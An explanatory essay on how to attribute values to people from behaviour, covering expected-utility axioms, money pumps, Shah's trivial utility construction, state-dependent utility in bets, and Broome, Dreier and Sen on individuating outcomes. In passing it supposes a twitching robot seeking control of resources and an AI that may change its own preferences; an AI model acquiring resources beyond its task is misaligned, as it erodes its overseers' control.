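# Behavioural and non-behavioural criteria for attributing values to people

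## What it means to say that a person values something

A person values something when they care about it for its own sake. A commuter usually wants a train ticket only because it gets them to work, so the ticket is not among their values, whereas the company of their children might be. Attributing values to someone means working out what they care about in this way, and distinguishing it from their beliefs and competence, which also affect what they do.

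Behaviour is the most plentiful evidence of what a person values, but it is ambiguous. Someone whose choices look erratic may have complicated values, or may have fairly simple ones and pursue them badly.

In August 2020, commenters on the web forum LessWrong debated whether people have a true goal behind the measures used to track it. They were responding to *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law* (Sotala, 2020), which linked to an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide to a goal once people aim at the measure itself. Dagon thought that a true goal might exist but have millions or billions of terms, only partly open to introspection. David Manheim objected that such a goal would still be coherent, however complex, and doubted that individuals have one. Dagon then questioned whether anyone can tell "chaotically-complex"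 values from incoherent ones, since no two decisions are exactly alike and an apparent inconsistency can always reflect some factor that nobody measured. Manheim answered that a model this flexible predicts nothing, and that there are good reasons to think human brains really are incoherent.

Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations (the theory of what goal-directed agents are), replied that from a purely behavioural perspective, the distinction between highly complex values and incoherence becomes meaningless at the boundaries, because "any set of actions can be justified via some values". He argued that humans are nevertheless incoherent, because we can give good partial descriptions of what they want (most people like food and sex) and they don't always pursue it sensibly. He also claimed that, to the extent that humans have values, those values are highly complex.

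These claims seem to conflict. If behaviour cannot distinguish complexity from incoherence, it is unclear how Demski could know that humans show both. Demski answered that people judge human values by more than behaviour, but did not say what else they use. Demski also offered little argument for human incoherence beyond the remark about food and sex, so the three claims still need testing on particular cases.

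### Choices, preferences and utility functions

A choice is the act of taking one option when others were open. An agent's policy is what it would do in every situation it could meet, including the many that never arise. An observer sees only a small part of a person's policy. A behavioural criterion attributes values on the basis of choices alone, actual or hypothetical, so it can use at most the whole policy. A non-behavioural criterion also uses something else, such as what the person sincerely reports, what they endorse on reflection, or the process that produced the choice.

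According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent prefers one option to another when the agent takes it to be more desirable or choice-worthy. Theorists have long disagreed about what kind of fact this is. Under revealed preference theory, popular among economists, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, side with the philosophers, holding that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. They add that people have preferences between things they cannot choose between, such as winning one lottery prize rather than another.

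Preferences rank outcomes, and the analyst decides how finely to describe those outcomes. "Being in Berkeley" can count as an outcome, and so can "being in Berkeley, tired, having come by way of San Jose". A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. A person is coherent relative to a stated set of outcomes when some utility function over those outcomes can represent their preferences.

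In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such a function exists for choices that involve risk. They considered preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and imposed four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: faced with any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
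- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A in the person's eyes, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B inside a larger lottery, and leaving the rest of it alone, never makes that lottery worse.

Their theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person always favours the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

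EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

The encyclopedia's example is a person who likes Cardiff best for a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. Suppose this person is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary. If we used 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok would get 4, and the numbers would describe the same preferences.

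The theorem provides a compact description of preferences that already obey the axioms. There are infinitely many lotteries over the three cities, and three numbers reproduce the person's ranking of them all. The numbers summarise the preferences but do not explain where they came from. The theorem does not require the person to have numbers in mind or to prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam.

Whether a person's preferences are complete depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just choices, they are automatically complete, since a person who must choose will choose something. If they are judgements, they can be incomplete, because someone may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty.

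People also break the axioms without feeling that they have made a mistake. In a case from the economist Maurice Allais, a person draws one of 100 tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many of the same people prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34, with nothing on the remaining tickets in either case. If the utility of getting nothing is set at zero, expected utility fits the first preference only if 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second only if it is smaller. No utility function over sums of money can fit both, but this shows only that the preferences are incoherent over sums of money. Some decision theorists conclude that these people are making a mistake, while others blame the independence axiom.

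### The traveller

Richard Ngo, who writes on AI and agency, described a simpler case in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). A traveller sets out from San Francisco and buys three rides at $50 each: one to San Jose, another on to Berkeley, and a last one home to San Francisco. The traveller is now where the journey began and $150 poorer. (The money stands for anything the traveller cares about.)

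The case goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's remark, repeated by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), that someone whose preferences among these three cities run in a circle will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Suppose that the only outcomes are the cities, and that each payment reveals a preference for the next city over the current one. Then San Jose must have a higher utility than San Francisco, Berkeley a higher one than San Jose, and San Francisco a higher one than Berkeley. No set of numbers can satisfy all three conditions. Each trade agrees with the person's preferences, but the whole series leaves them worse off by their own standards. Philosophers call this loss a money pump, and *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) presents such arguments as a way to show that cyclic preferences are irrational.

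On this reading, the traveller is confused. Perhaps the next city always looked better than the current one, and the traveller never added up the fares.

A more charitable reading is that the traveller likes round trips. The traveller then ranks histories, which are complete courses of events including every action along the way, and ranks a history with a circular tour above one spent at home with the $150. The money is no more wasted than money spent on a Ferris wheel ride. Stuart Armstrong offers another innocent explanation in *Consistencies as meta-preferences*. A person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose will keep paying to travel between the three cities, and this makes perfect sense. Armstrong concludes that observing behaviour is not enough to tell whether someone is consistent.

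The axioms do not settle which reading is right. As Ngo pointed out, they apply to preferences over hypothetical lotteries at a single moment, whereas the traveller makes three actual choices one after another. To conclude from the payments that the traveller is incoherent, an observer has to assume that the traveller could have stayed put, that the traveller's tastes did not change along the way, and that being in San Francisco after the tour is the same outcome as being there before it. Each assumption may well be true, but the record of payments does not establish any of them. Ngo later lost confidence in the essay's two formal definitions of coherence, but stood by its general argument. The traveller case does not need either definition, since the sequence of payments is enough to raise the problem. A longer record would not remove the problem, because any behaviour fits some utility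 function if outcomes can be whole histories.

### Three questions about a person

The dispute over the traveller is about what the traveller values, which is a different question from what the traveller will do next or what would be good for the traveller. A ticket clerk who has seen the loop ten times can predict the eleventh without any opinion about why it happens. Even if the traveller does love round trips, the traveller may still be better off at home, saving for the rent.

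Economists have often used a single preference ranking to answer all three. In their entry on preferences, in the same encyclopedia as *Decision Theory*, Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff present an objection from the economist Amartya Sen. People choose partly out of commitment, for example to a tradition or a moral rule, as well as out of concern for their own welfare. Someone who keeps a costly promise may know that breaking it would have left them better off. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff infer that preferences can be judgements of welfare or the basis of choice, but not both at once. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman mostly defends the way economists use preferences to explain and predict behaviour, but he too rejects attempts to define preferences by choices, or welfare by preferences.

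Knowing what a person values matters most to people who act on that knowledge. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it out of reach. In that case, the host would make matters worse while trying to be kind. A friend who knows the guest well has a better chance of judging what the guest wants.

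What it means to value something matters to economists because it affects their policy advice. *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes a firm consensus among economists before behavioural economics took off in the 1980s and 1990s. They assumed that each person's preferences were complete, consistent, independent of irrelevant features of the situation, and revealed in choice, and they used those preferences to measure welfare. Behavioural research then found systematic patterns of choice that break these assumptions. If the wording of an official form changes what people choose, an economist can no longer infer from their choices which policy they prefer.

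Designers of systems that learn from people face the problem on a larger scale. Kleinberg and colleagues model an online platform whose designers want to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay. In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. When an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one; otherwise the reflective side decides whether to leave. If users had no impulsive side, longer sessions would mean happier users. Because they do have one, a change to the platform can lengthen sessions by triggering impulse more often, and users may get less out of the platform as a result. Session length alone therefore does not show whether a change has made users happier. Kleinberg and colleagues also count the reflective side's preferences as the person's actual ones. The model depends on this decision, which no usage data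 could supply.

Work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, often skips this step. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 of the more heavily cited papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that most do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They had already excluded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, so the omission occurs even in work that addresses the topic directly. Some papers do define values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) equates them with "systematic preferences", so that people given a choice will consistently pick the option with the highest value. This behavioural criterion does not by itself resolve the traveller case, since the observer must still decide what the traveller was choosing between.

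Collecting more preferences does not avoid the issue either. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that one could ask a person to make infinitely many comparisons, so whoever asks must select a few. To find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer might ask about telling the truth when a lie would be kinder, but choosing that question already requires some idea of what integrity is.

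To find out what the traveller values, an observer therefore has to describe the outcomes, decide whether a round trip is one of them, and check whether the traveller's choices are consistent over them. The observer also has to check whether the proposed values explain anything, and then separate what the traveller wants from what the traveller believes and from plain mistakes. Evidence from speech, reflection and the brain can help with that separation. Finally, the observer has to weigh all of this together.

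## How to find values that fit any behaviour

An observer can make the traveller's loop look sensible by changing either what counts as an outcome or the beliefs attributed to the traveller. Both methods apply very widely, even to things that plainly have no values, and a short proof is enough to show this for each.

### Changing the outcomes

In 2018 Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, asked whether someone who knew an agent's entire policy could tell whether the agent was maximising expected utility. Shah concluded that this knowledge would not help, because some utility function fits every policy. To build one:

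1. List every situation the agent could meet, and write down what it would do in each. A situation here means the whole history so far, including everything the agent has done and observed.
2. Collect all the complete histories in which the agent always does what the list says. Call this set H.
3. Let U(h) = 1 if the history h is in H, and U(h) = 0 if it is not.

H contains every history in which the actions match the policy, so an agent that follows its policy always ends up with a history in H, whatever happens in the world. Its expected utility is therefore 1. Since U is never greater than 1, no other policy has a higher expected utility.

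The agent does not need to know how the world will respond. Suppose it will rain with probability 0.3. H then contains histories with rain and histories without it, all worth 1, and the average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1. A policy with any chance of leading to a different action scores less than 1. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, H has to include both, and the agent counts as indifferent between them.

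Shah applied this to a robot that only twitches. H is the set of histories in which the robot twitches at every step, and U ranks these above all others. The robot therefore maximises expected utility, although it is hard to see it as having any preferences.

Values that fit the traveller are just as easy to find. As far as anyone has seen, the traveller's policy is to buy the three rides. The observer can assign 1 to a history that contains all three rides and 0 to a history in which the traveller stays at home with the $150. Dating the outcomes is also enough, without using whole histories. The observer can say that the traveller prefers San Jose at the first step, Berkeley at the second and San Francisco at the third, each time by enough to cover the fare. These preferences are not circular, because San Francisco before the tour and San Francisco after it are now different outcomes.

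The same method works for Allais's case. To fit the common pattern of choices, the function can assign 1 to histories in which the person takes the certain $2,400 when offered the first pair of options and the chance of $2,500 when offered the second.

This does not contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because their axioms let the analyst decide what counts as an outcome. If every choice leads to a history the person has never faced before and will never face again, no two choices can conflict. A limit on how finely the analyst may describe outcomes would block the construction, but the axioms include no such limit.

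Shah's own version gave each action 1 if it matched the policy and 0 if it did not, then added up the scores. This works if every policy runs for the same number of steps. Over ten steps, for example, the agent's actual policy scores 10, and any policy that departs from it scores at most 9. The method can fail if the agent's actions affect how long the agent lasts. Suppose that the robot's motor burns out after three twitches, but that skipping the first twitch would let the motor cool and allow ten more. Twitching from the start scores 3 and resting first scores 10, so the function that was meant to fit the robot's behaviour gives a higher score to something the robot does not do.

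A commenter on Shah's essay, who had co-written *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), suggested the repair used in the steps above, which is to reward membership of H instead of each matching action. Once the robot has rested, its history is permanently outside H, and no number of later twitches can make up for it. Shah agreed and explained that the original version had assumed an agent that never stops.

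Under the repaired function, every continuation is worth 0 after a single departure from the policy, so the policy's next action merely ties with every other option. Steep discounting solves both problems. If an action that matches the policy at step t is worth 1/3ᵗ, all the later actions together can add at most half as much, because 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2. Later actions can therefore never make up for departing from the policy now, however long the agent lasts and whatever it did before.

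Leike and colleagues had used H for a different purpose, to show that a suitable reward function exists for the behaviour people want from an AI system. A reward function is machine learning's counterpart of a utility function, and scores what a system does as it goes along. They let H be the set of histories in which the system behaves as intended, and rewarded the system every few steps if and only if its history was in H. They called this example trivial. The example does not show whether a real system could represent such a function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and apply it correctly to new cases.

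An observer usually has only one course of events to explain, so an even simpler function can fit it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out that an agent could always have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other. Such functions also exist for inanimate things, such as a falling stone. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, observes that every object in the universe perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

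The simplest utility function that fits any behaviour gives every history the same number, say 0. Every policy then has an expected utility of 0, so every policy is optimal. An observer can write this function down before seeing the agent do anything. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) gives indifference between all outcomes as one possible interpretation of a creature twitching on the ground.

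One could reasonably insist that a person who pays $50 for a ride is clearly not indifferent, but this rules out only the constant function. The table compares both functions with a third, on which the traveller cares only about money.

| Course of events | Utility if only money matters | Utility if only following the policy matters | Utility if nothing matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 150 | 0 | 0 |
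| Ride to San Jose and stop there | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ride on to Berkeley and stop there | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete the loop | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The loop is the worst option in the first column of numbers, the best in the second, and tied for best in the third.

### Changing the beliefs

Beliefs give an observer similar freedom, because an action reveals what a person wants only if we already know what they believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of behaviourism traces this point to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, who each published it in 1957. Someone who leaves their umbrella at home may want to stay dry but expect sunshine, or may think it might rain but not mind getting wet.

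In *Perceiving*, Chisholm argues against attempts to define beliefs without psychological terms. In his example, Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. Such a definition might treat this expectation as a bodily state that meeting the aunt would satisfy and missing her would disrupt. But Jones might meet his aunt and take her for someone else, or go to the railway station believing it is the bus terminal and be surprised to find her there. To exclude such cases, the definition has to mention what else Jones believes and whether he is looking for his aunt or has more pressing things to do, which brings back the sort of psychological terms it was meant to replace.

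Chisholm raised a related problem for the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who had suggested that to believe something is to act in a way that would tend to satisfy your desires if the belief were true. Some people who went over Niagara Falls wanted to survive and believed, correctly, that the water at the bottom is deep. Going over did not tend to satisfy their desire to survive.

A change of beliefs can also explain the traveller's payments without any love of round trips. Perhaps the traveller wanted to see a friend and believed she was in San Jose, then heard she had gone to Berkeley, and then that she had gone back to San Francisco. This traveller has a simple value and poor information, but the payments are the same as before.

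For choices between bets, the trade-off between beliefs and values has an exact form. Let P(s) be the probability that a person gives to a state of the world s, such as rain, and let u(x) be the utility of a prize x. An act f yields the prize f(s) in state s, so its expected utility is the sum over all states of

P(s) × u(f(s)).

Now choose different probabilities P′(s), making sure that no state the person thought possible gets a probability of zero. Replace the old utilities with new ones:

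u′(s, x) = u(x) × P(s) / P′(s).

In each state, the new probability multiplied by the new utility is

P′(s) × u(f(s)) × P(s) / P′(s) = P(s) × u(f(s)),

because P′(s) cancels. Every term in the sum is the same as before, so every act keeps its expected utility and the ranking of acts does not change. A person with the new beliefs and new values would make exactly the same choices as a person with the old ones.

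For example, suppose a person can choose between a bet that pays 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and a sure payment of 3. Ann thinks rain has a probability of 0.5, and her utility for money equals the amount. The bet is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her, so she prefers it.

Bob thinks the probability of rain is only 0.1. To make him choose as Ann does, we multiply his utility of money in rain by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and his utility of money in dry weather by 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. Perhaps money is more useful to Bob in rain because his roof leaks and he will need cash.

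| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Utility of 10 in rain | 10 | 50 |
| Utility of 3 in rain | 3 | 15 |
| Utility of 3 in dry weather | 3 | 5/3 |
| Expected utility of the bet | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 |
| Expected utility of the sure 3 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 3 | 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5/3 = 3 |

Ann and Bob will also agree about every other bet on the weather. For instance, both would swap this one for any sure payment above 5. Their choices depend only on the product of probability and utility in each state, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot separate the two. If the observer learned by some other means that Bob puts the chance of rain at 0.1, the observer could work out from his choices how much more he cares about money when it rains.

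The method is more limited than the one that changes the outcomes. It starts from a person whose preferences some utility function already represents, and finds other beliefs and values that represent them equally well. It does not turn incoherent preferences into coherent ones. (An observer can also vary how well the person turns beliefs and values into action, which adds a further unknown.)

The trade-off also requires the same sum of money to have different utilities in different states, so 10 in the rain and 10 in dry weather are in effect different outcomes. Economists call this state-dependent utility. If we changed Bob's probability but not the utility of money, the bet would be worth only 0.1 × 10 = 1 to him and he would take the sure 3.

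State dependence is plausible. Insurance economists commonly assume that the value of money to a person depends on their health, as Baccelli notes in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015). Baccelli also describes a political expert who believes a certain candidate will win an election, but considers that result so disastrous that no payoff would matter to her if it happened. Her bets would therefore badly mislead anyone trying to infer her forecast from them.

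The best-known theory of how to recover beliefs from choices seems to rule this out, but its result depends on assuming that a prize has the same utility in every state. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences between acts satisfy certain postulates, then a probability function and a utility function represent them. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. The probability function is also unique, but only under the assumption about prizes. Ann's preferences can satisfy all of Savage's postulates. Bob has the same preferences between bets, so his can too, and Savage's method would attribute Ann's beliefs to both of them.

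The postulates do exclude some other kinds of state dependence. As *Context-dependent Utilities* explains, one postulate requires a person's preference between two constant acts (acts that each give the same prize in every state) to be the same whichever event it is conditional on. Another requires bets to indicate the same beliefs whatever the size of the prize.

Baccelli shows how each of them can fail, using a case that the mathematician Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mrs Smith needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she wants to know what he thinks of her chances. A decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets on the result.

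Suppose Mr Smith would give up all worldly concerns and prefer to have less money if his wife's operation failed and she died. He puts the chance of failure at 1/3. For him, x dollars have a utility of x if the operation succeeds and −x if it fails. A bet that pays $1 if the operation fails is then worth 1/3 × (−1) = −1/3 to him, and a bet that pays $1 on an impossible event is worth 0. He prefers the second bet, so judging by his bets, he thinks the impossible event is more likely than the failure of the operation. His preferences break the postulate about constant acts, since he prefers more money if the operation succeeds and less if it fails.

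Suppose instead that Mr Smith would become more cautious as a widower, so that x dollars would have a utility of √x if the operation failed. This time he thinks that failure has a probability of 0.5. Compare a bet on failure with a bet on an event of probability 0.1 that can happen only if the operation succeeds. With a prize of $100, the bet on failure is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, and the other is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. With a prize of $9, the bet on failure is worth 0.5 × √9 = 1.5, and the other is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. He therefore prefers the bet on failure when the prize is $9 and the other bet when it is $100, although his beliefs have not changed. Baccelli argues that a rational person can have these preferences, even though they violate the postulate that the measurement requires.

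In both of these cases, a careful observer could tell from Mr Smith's choices that something was wrong. If his reaction were milder, the observer could not tell. Suppose that he thinks the operation has an even chance of success, and that each dollar would be worth half as much to him if his wife died. A bet that pays a dollars on success and b dollars on failure is then worth 0.5a + 0.25b to him. For a second surgeon, who cares about money equally in both cases and puts the chance of success at 2/3, the same bet is worth (2/3)a + (1/3)b. This is always 4/3 of its worth to Mr Smith, so the two surgeons rank all bets on the operation alike. The decision theorist would therefore tell Mrs Smith that her husband puts her chances at two in three, when he thinks they are even.

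Baccelli concludes that any complete solution must use preferences that extend beyond choices. On this view, a purely behavioural criterion cannot recover even an ideally consistent person's beliefs, and so cannot recover how much they care about a prize in each state.

### Why some attributions are still better than others

These constructions do not predict anything new. To write down U for the traveller, an observer must already know what the traveller would do in each situation, and U only restates this. An observer who has seen only the three rides can write two functions that both fit them, one in which the traveller sets off again the next morning and another in which the traveller never leaves home again.

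When we say that someone values something, we usually mean more than that a utility function fits their behaviour. If a robot really wanted to twitch as much as possible, we would expect it to protect its motor. A commenter on Shah's essay worried that such a robot might seek control of resources in case it broke down. Shah replied that the robot was not trying to maximise anything, and that if it broke down, it must have been maximising a utility function that gave 1 to its breaking at that exact moment. *Comment on Coherence arguments* agrees that some utility function fits any behaviour, but treats the question of whether it is a good idea to model a particular thing this way as separate.

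The constructions also do not show that all attributions are equally good. Ann and Bob bet alike, but you should expect different advice if you asked each of them whether to cancel a picnic. *Realism and representations in decision theory* makes the general point that theories can represent the same preferences in several ways, not all of which are psychologically equivalent. Someone who thinks that preferences are only patterns of choice could reply that Ann and Bob do not really differ, but this is hard to accept when one of them may be a much better guide to the probability of rain.

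Grace argues that coherence, too, depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, so an outsider who can rationalise its behaviour has not shown that it is coherent. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the stop. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are still, but the second couple has a reason to settle their disagreement and drive off.

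Grace and Shah debated whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Shah used the construction to reject the argument that such systems must be goal-directed because they will be coherent. Grace accepts that coherence does not rule out any behaviour, but thinks it can still make some behaviour more likely. A system with conflicting preferences has an incentive to change them if it can notice the conflict, cares about it and can do something about it.

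The same reasoning applies to the traveller. Someone who loves round trips has no reason to regret the $150, but someone who kept being tempted by the next city and would rather have had the money has a reason to stay at home next time. If they stay at home, an observer can easily write a new utility function that fits the change, but it will not explain why they stopped travelling.

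## Deciding which differences between outcomes count

Any behaviour looks consistent if outcomes are distinguished finely enough, so an observer has to decide which outcomes count as the same before testing anyone for consistency. An evening at home on Monday and one on Tuesday are different events, but for most purposes we would call them the same outcome. However, an observer who treats too many outcomes as the same will judge people to be confused when they have good reasons for what they do.

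### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome used this problem to attack a popular view of rationality. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he describes a Humean, named after David Hume, as someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, while an extreme Humean denies this. For example, if you prefer what A will bring about to what B will bring about, and do not otherwise care which you do, a moderate Humean would say it is irrational to prefer B. Moderate Humeans also require preferences to be consistent, and in particular transitive.

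Broome's test case is a man called Maurice, who chooses staying at home over visiting Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. His preferences seem circular.

Maurice replies that they do not. If he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he would look like a coward, whereas nobody thinks less of him for missing Rome. He therefore counts two different ways of staying at home, and a utility function over four outcomes fits all his choices:

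| Maurice's options | What he picks | What he turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home, having turned down Rome (3) | Rome (2) |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome (2) | Mountaineering (1) |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering (1) | Home, having turned down the mountains (0) |

This defence is reasonable, but anyone else could use it too. Suppose a person chooses between options two at a time, and we describe each option partly by what the person would be turning down. Transitivity then rules out no pattern of choices. Three options make three pairs and six outcomes, and each outcome belongs to only one pair, so we can assign 1 to whatever the person picks and 0 to whatever they turn down without any two choices conflicting. Ten options make 45 pairs and 90 outcomes, and the same method works even if the person tossed a coin for all 45 choices.

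Broome suggests two ways to prevent this. One is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice then has two ways of staying at home if looking like a coward is a good reason to avoid something. Otherwise he has only one, and his preferences are circular. The other way is to let Maurice draw as many distinctions as he likes, but to require him to be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference between them makes a preference rational. Without such a difference, both ways of staying at home must get the same number. His preferences would require that number to be higher than Rome's and lower than mountaineering's, which is impossible because Rome's number is higher than mountaineering's.

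Either way, there must be some differences that it is irrational to care about. A moderate Humean cannot accept this, because moderate Humeans hold that no single preference is irrational. Broome concludes that requiring consistency rules anything out only if rationality also limits what people may prefer, so the moderate Humean must either become an extreme Humean or give up Humeanism.

A moderate Humean could answer that decision theory was never meant to choose how outcomes are described. Textbook problems about betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn assume that the bettor cares only about the money. If the bettor also enjoys the sight of a red ball, the problem has been described wrongly. Likewise, if home, Rome and mountaineering cover everything Maurice cares about, his preferences are circular, and if they do not, the list was wrong. The Humean can say this without criticising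 any single preference. This seems a fair defence, but it does not help the observer, since somebody still has to decide which list is right.

It is sometimes easy to decide which differences between outcomes count. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred a programme that would save 200 people to one with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. When the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, most preferred a 1/3 chance that nobody would die to the certainty that 400 would. Calling these answers inconsistent assumes that saving 200 of the 600 and letting 400 die are the same outcome. Few people would object to that assumption, but it is a judgement about what matters to the people answering, and their answers alone do not establish it.

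Broome's rules concern what a person could rationally care about, but an observer attributing values wants to know what the person does care about, which may be different. Grace imagines a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day. Grace says the creature faces no obvious pressure from within to change, since it is not incoherent. Under Broome's rules, the creature is irrational if the day of the week is no reason to value a ball more. For attributing values, Grace's verdict is better, provided the creature really does care about Tuesdays and has not just lost track of the exchange rate.

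### Asking people which distinctions they drew

The philosopher James Dreier wanted to keep moderate Humeanism while still being able to call some people inconsistent. In *Rational Preference* (1996) he agreed that describing outcomes finely threatens to "trivialize the axioms", and he explained how they lose their content. Some preferences are practical, meaning that a person could act on them. Maurice can choose between mountaineering and staying at home, but he cannot choose between mountaineering and having turned down Rome to stay at home. He can turn down Rome only if somebody offers it to him, and then his options are Rome and home, not mountaineering. Dreier calls a preference between two outcomes that a person could not choose between impractical.

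Maurice's six finely described outcomes make fifteen pairs, but only three of those pairs are choices he could face. His preferences between the outcomes in the other twelve pairs are impractical. Each outcome appears in only one possible choice, so transitivity can connect two practical preferences only through an impractical one. With ten options, there are 4,005 pairs of outcomes, of which only 45 are possible choices. Whether someone's preferences are transitive therefore depends largely on preferences that no behaviour could reveal.

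Dreier thinks the problem remains even if we ignore what a person turned down. Suppose someone chooses X over Y on one day, Y over Z on another and Z over X on a third. The first day's Y is not quite the same as the second day's, because the choices happen at different times and probably differ in other ways. He therefore thinks nobody could reveal intransitive preferences through behaviour alone.

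His solution is to ask Maurice whether he chooses mountaineering over home because he cares about what staying at home would mean when he could have gone to the mountains. If so, his preferences are rational. If he had not noticed that his preferences form a circle, or had noticed but did not care about any difference the alternative makes, he is irrational. We can also ask Maurice to imagine a choice he can never face, between going mountaineering and being at home having turned down Rome. If he would rather be at home, he has nothing against being there, and turning down the mountains is what bothers him.

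That last question does not suit everyone who chooses as Maurice does. Suppose that his cousin makes the same three choices for different reasons. She likes climbing more than being at home, and likes Rome more than climbing, but in Rome she becomes homesick if she knows that she could have stayed at home. Her ranking is:

1. Rome, having turned down the mountains
2. Mountaineering
3. Home
4. Rome, having turned down home

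If we put Maurice's question to her, she will say that she would rather go mountaineering than be at home having turned down Rome. That answer would have counted against Maurice, yet her preferences are as orderly as his. She distinguishes two ways of visiting Rome, just as he distinguishes two ways of staying at home. It would be better to ask each of them first why they chose as they did, and then check whether the answer fits all three choices.

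Dreier's proposal uses a non-behavioural criterion before the question of mistakes comes up. It relies on people knowing, and being willing to say, which distinctions they drew. When they do, their answer can settle much of the question of which differences count. In another of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than it had at $5. An observer could suppose that it likes agreeing to things. A person who did the same would probably say that they wanted a good membership and to keep their money, and by that standard they did badly.

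### Manners at the table

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1993) argued more generally that nobody can determine whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. He called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused".

One of his examples concerns a guest at dinner. The fruit basket holds a single apple, and the guest politely takes nothing. Had there been two apples, the guest would have taken one. This breaks a condition called contraction consistency, which requires that if you pick something from a larger menu, you also pick it from any smaller menu that still includes it:

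| Menu | The guest's choice |
|---|---|
| Nothing, this apple, another apple | This apple |
| Nothing, this apple | Nothing |

Nobody who knows about table manners would think that the guest was confused. Similarly, someone who thinks it greedy to take the largest slice of cake will take the smaller of two slices, but will switch to the other one if the host adds an even larger third slice.

A menu can also change what people believe. In 1957 R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon when offered salmon or steak. The waiter then says that snails and frogs' legs are also available. The diner dislikes both but switches to steak, because a kitchen that serves such things can probably be trusted to cook a steak. Like the guest, the diner breaks contraction consistency, but because of new information about the chef rather than a rule of good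 behaviour. Someone who sees only the choices cannot tell which of these explanations is correct, or whether the person was just careless.

One could reply that the examples are badly described. If the options are "take the last apple", "take an apple when others remain" and "take nothing", the guest's choices no longer conflict. This description mentions whether other apples remain in the basket but not the rule of manners, so it seems that consistency can still be a feature of behaviour if the observer describes the behaviour properly.

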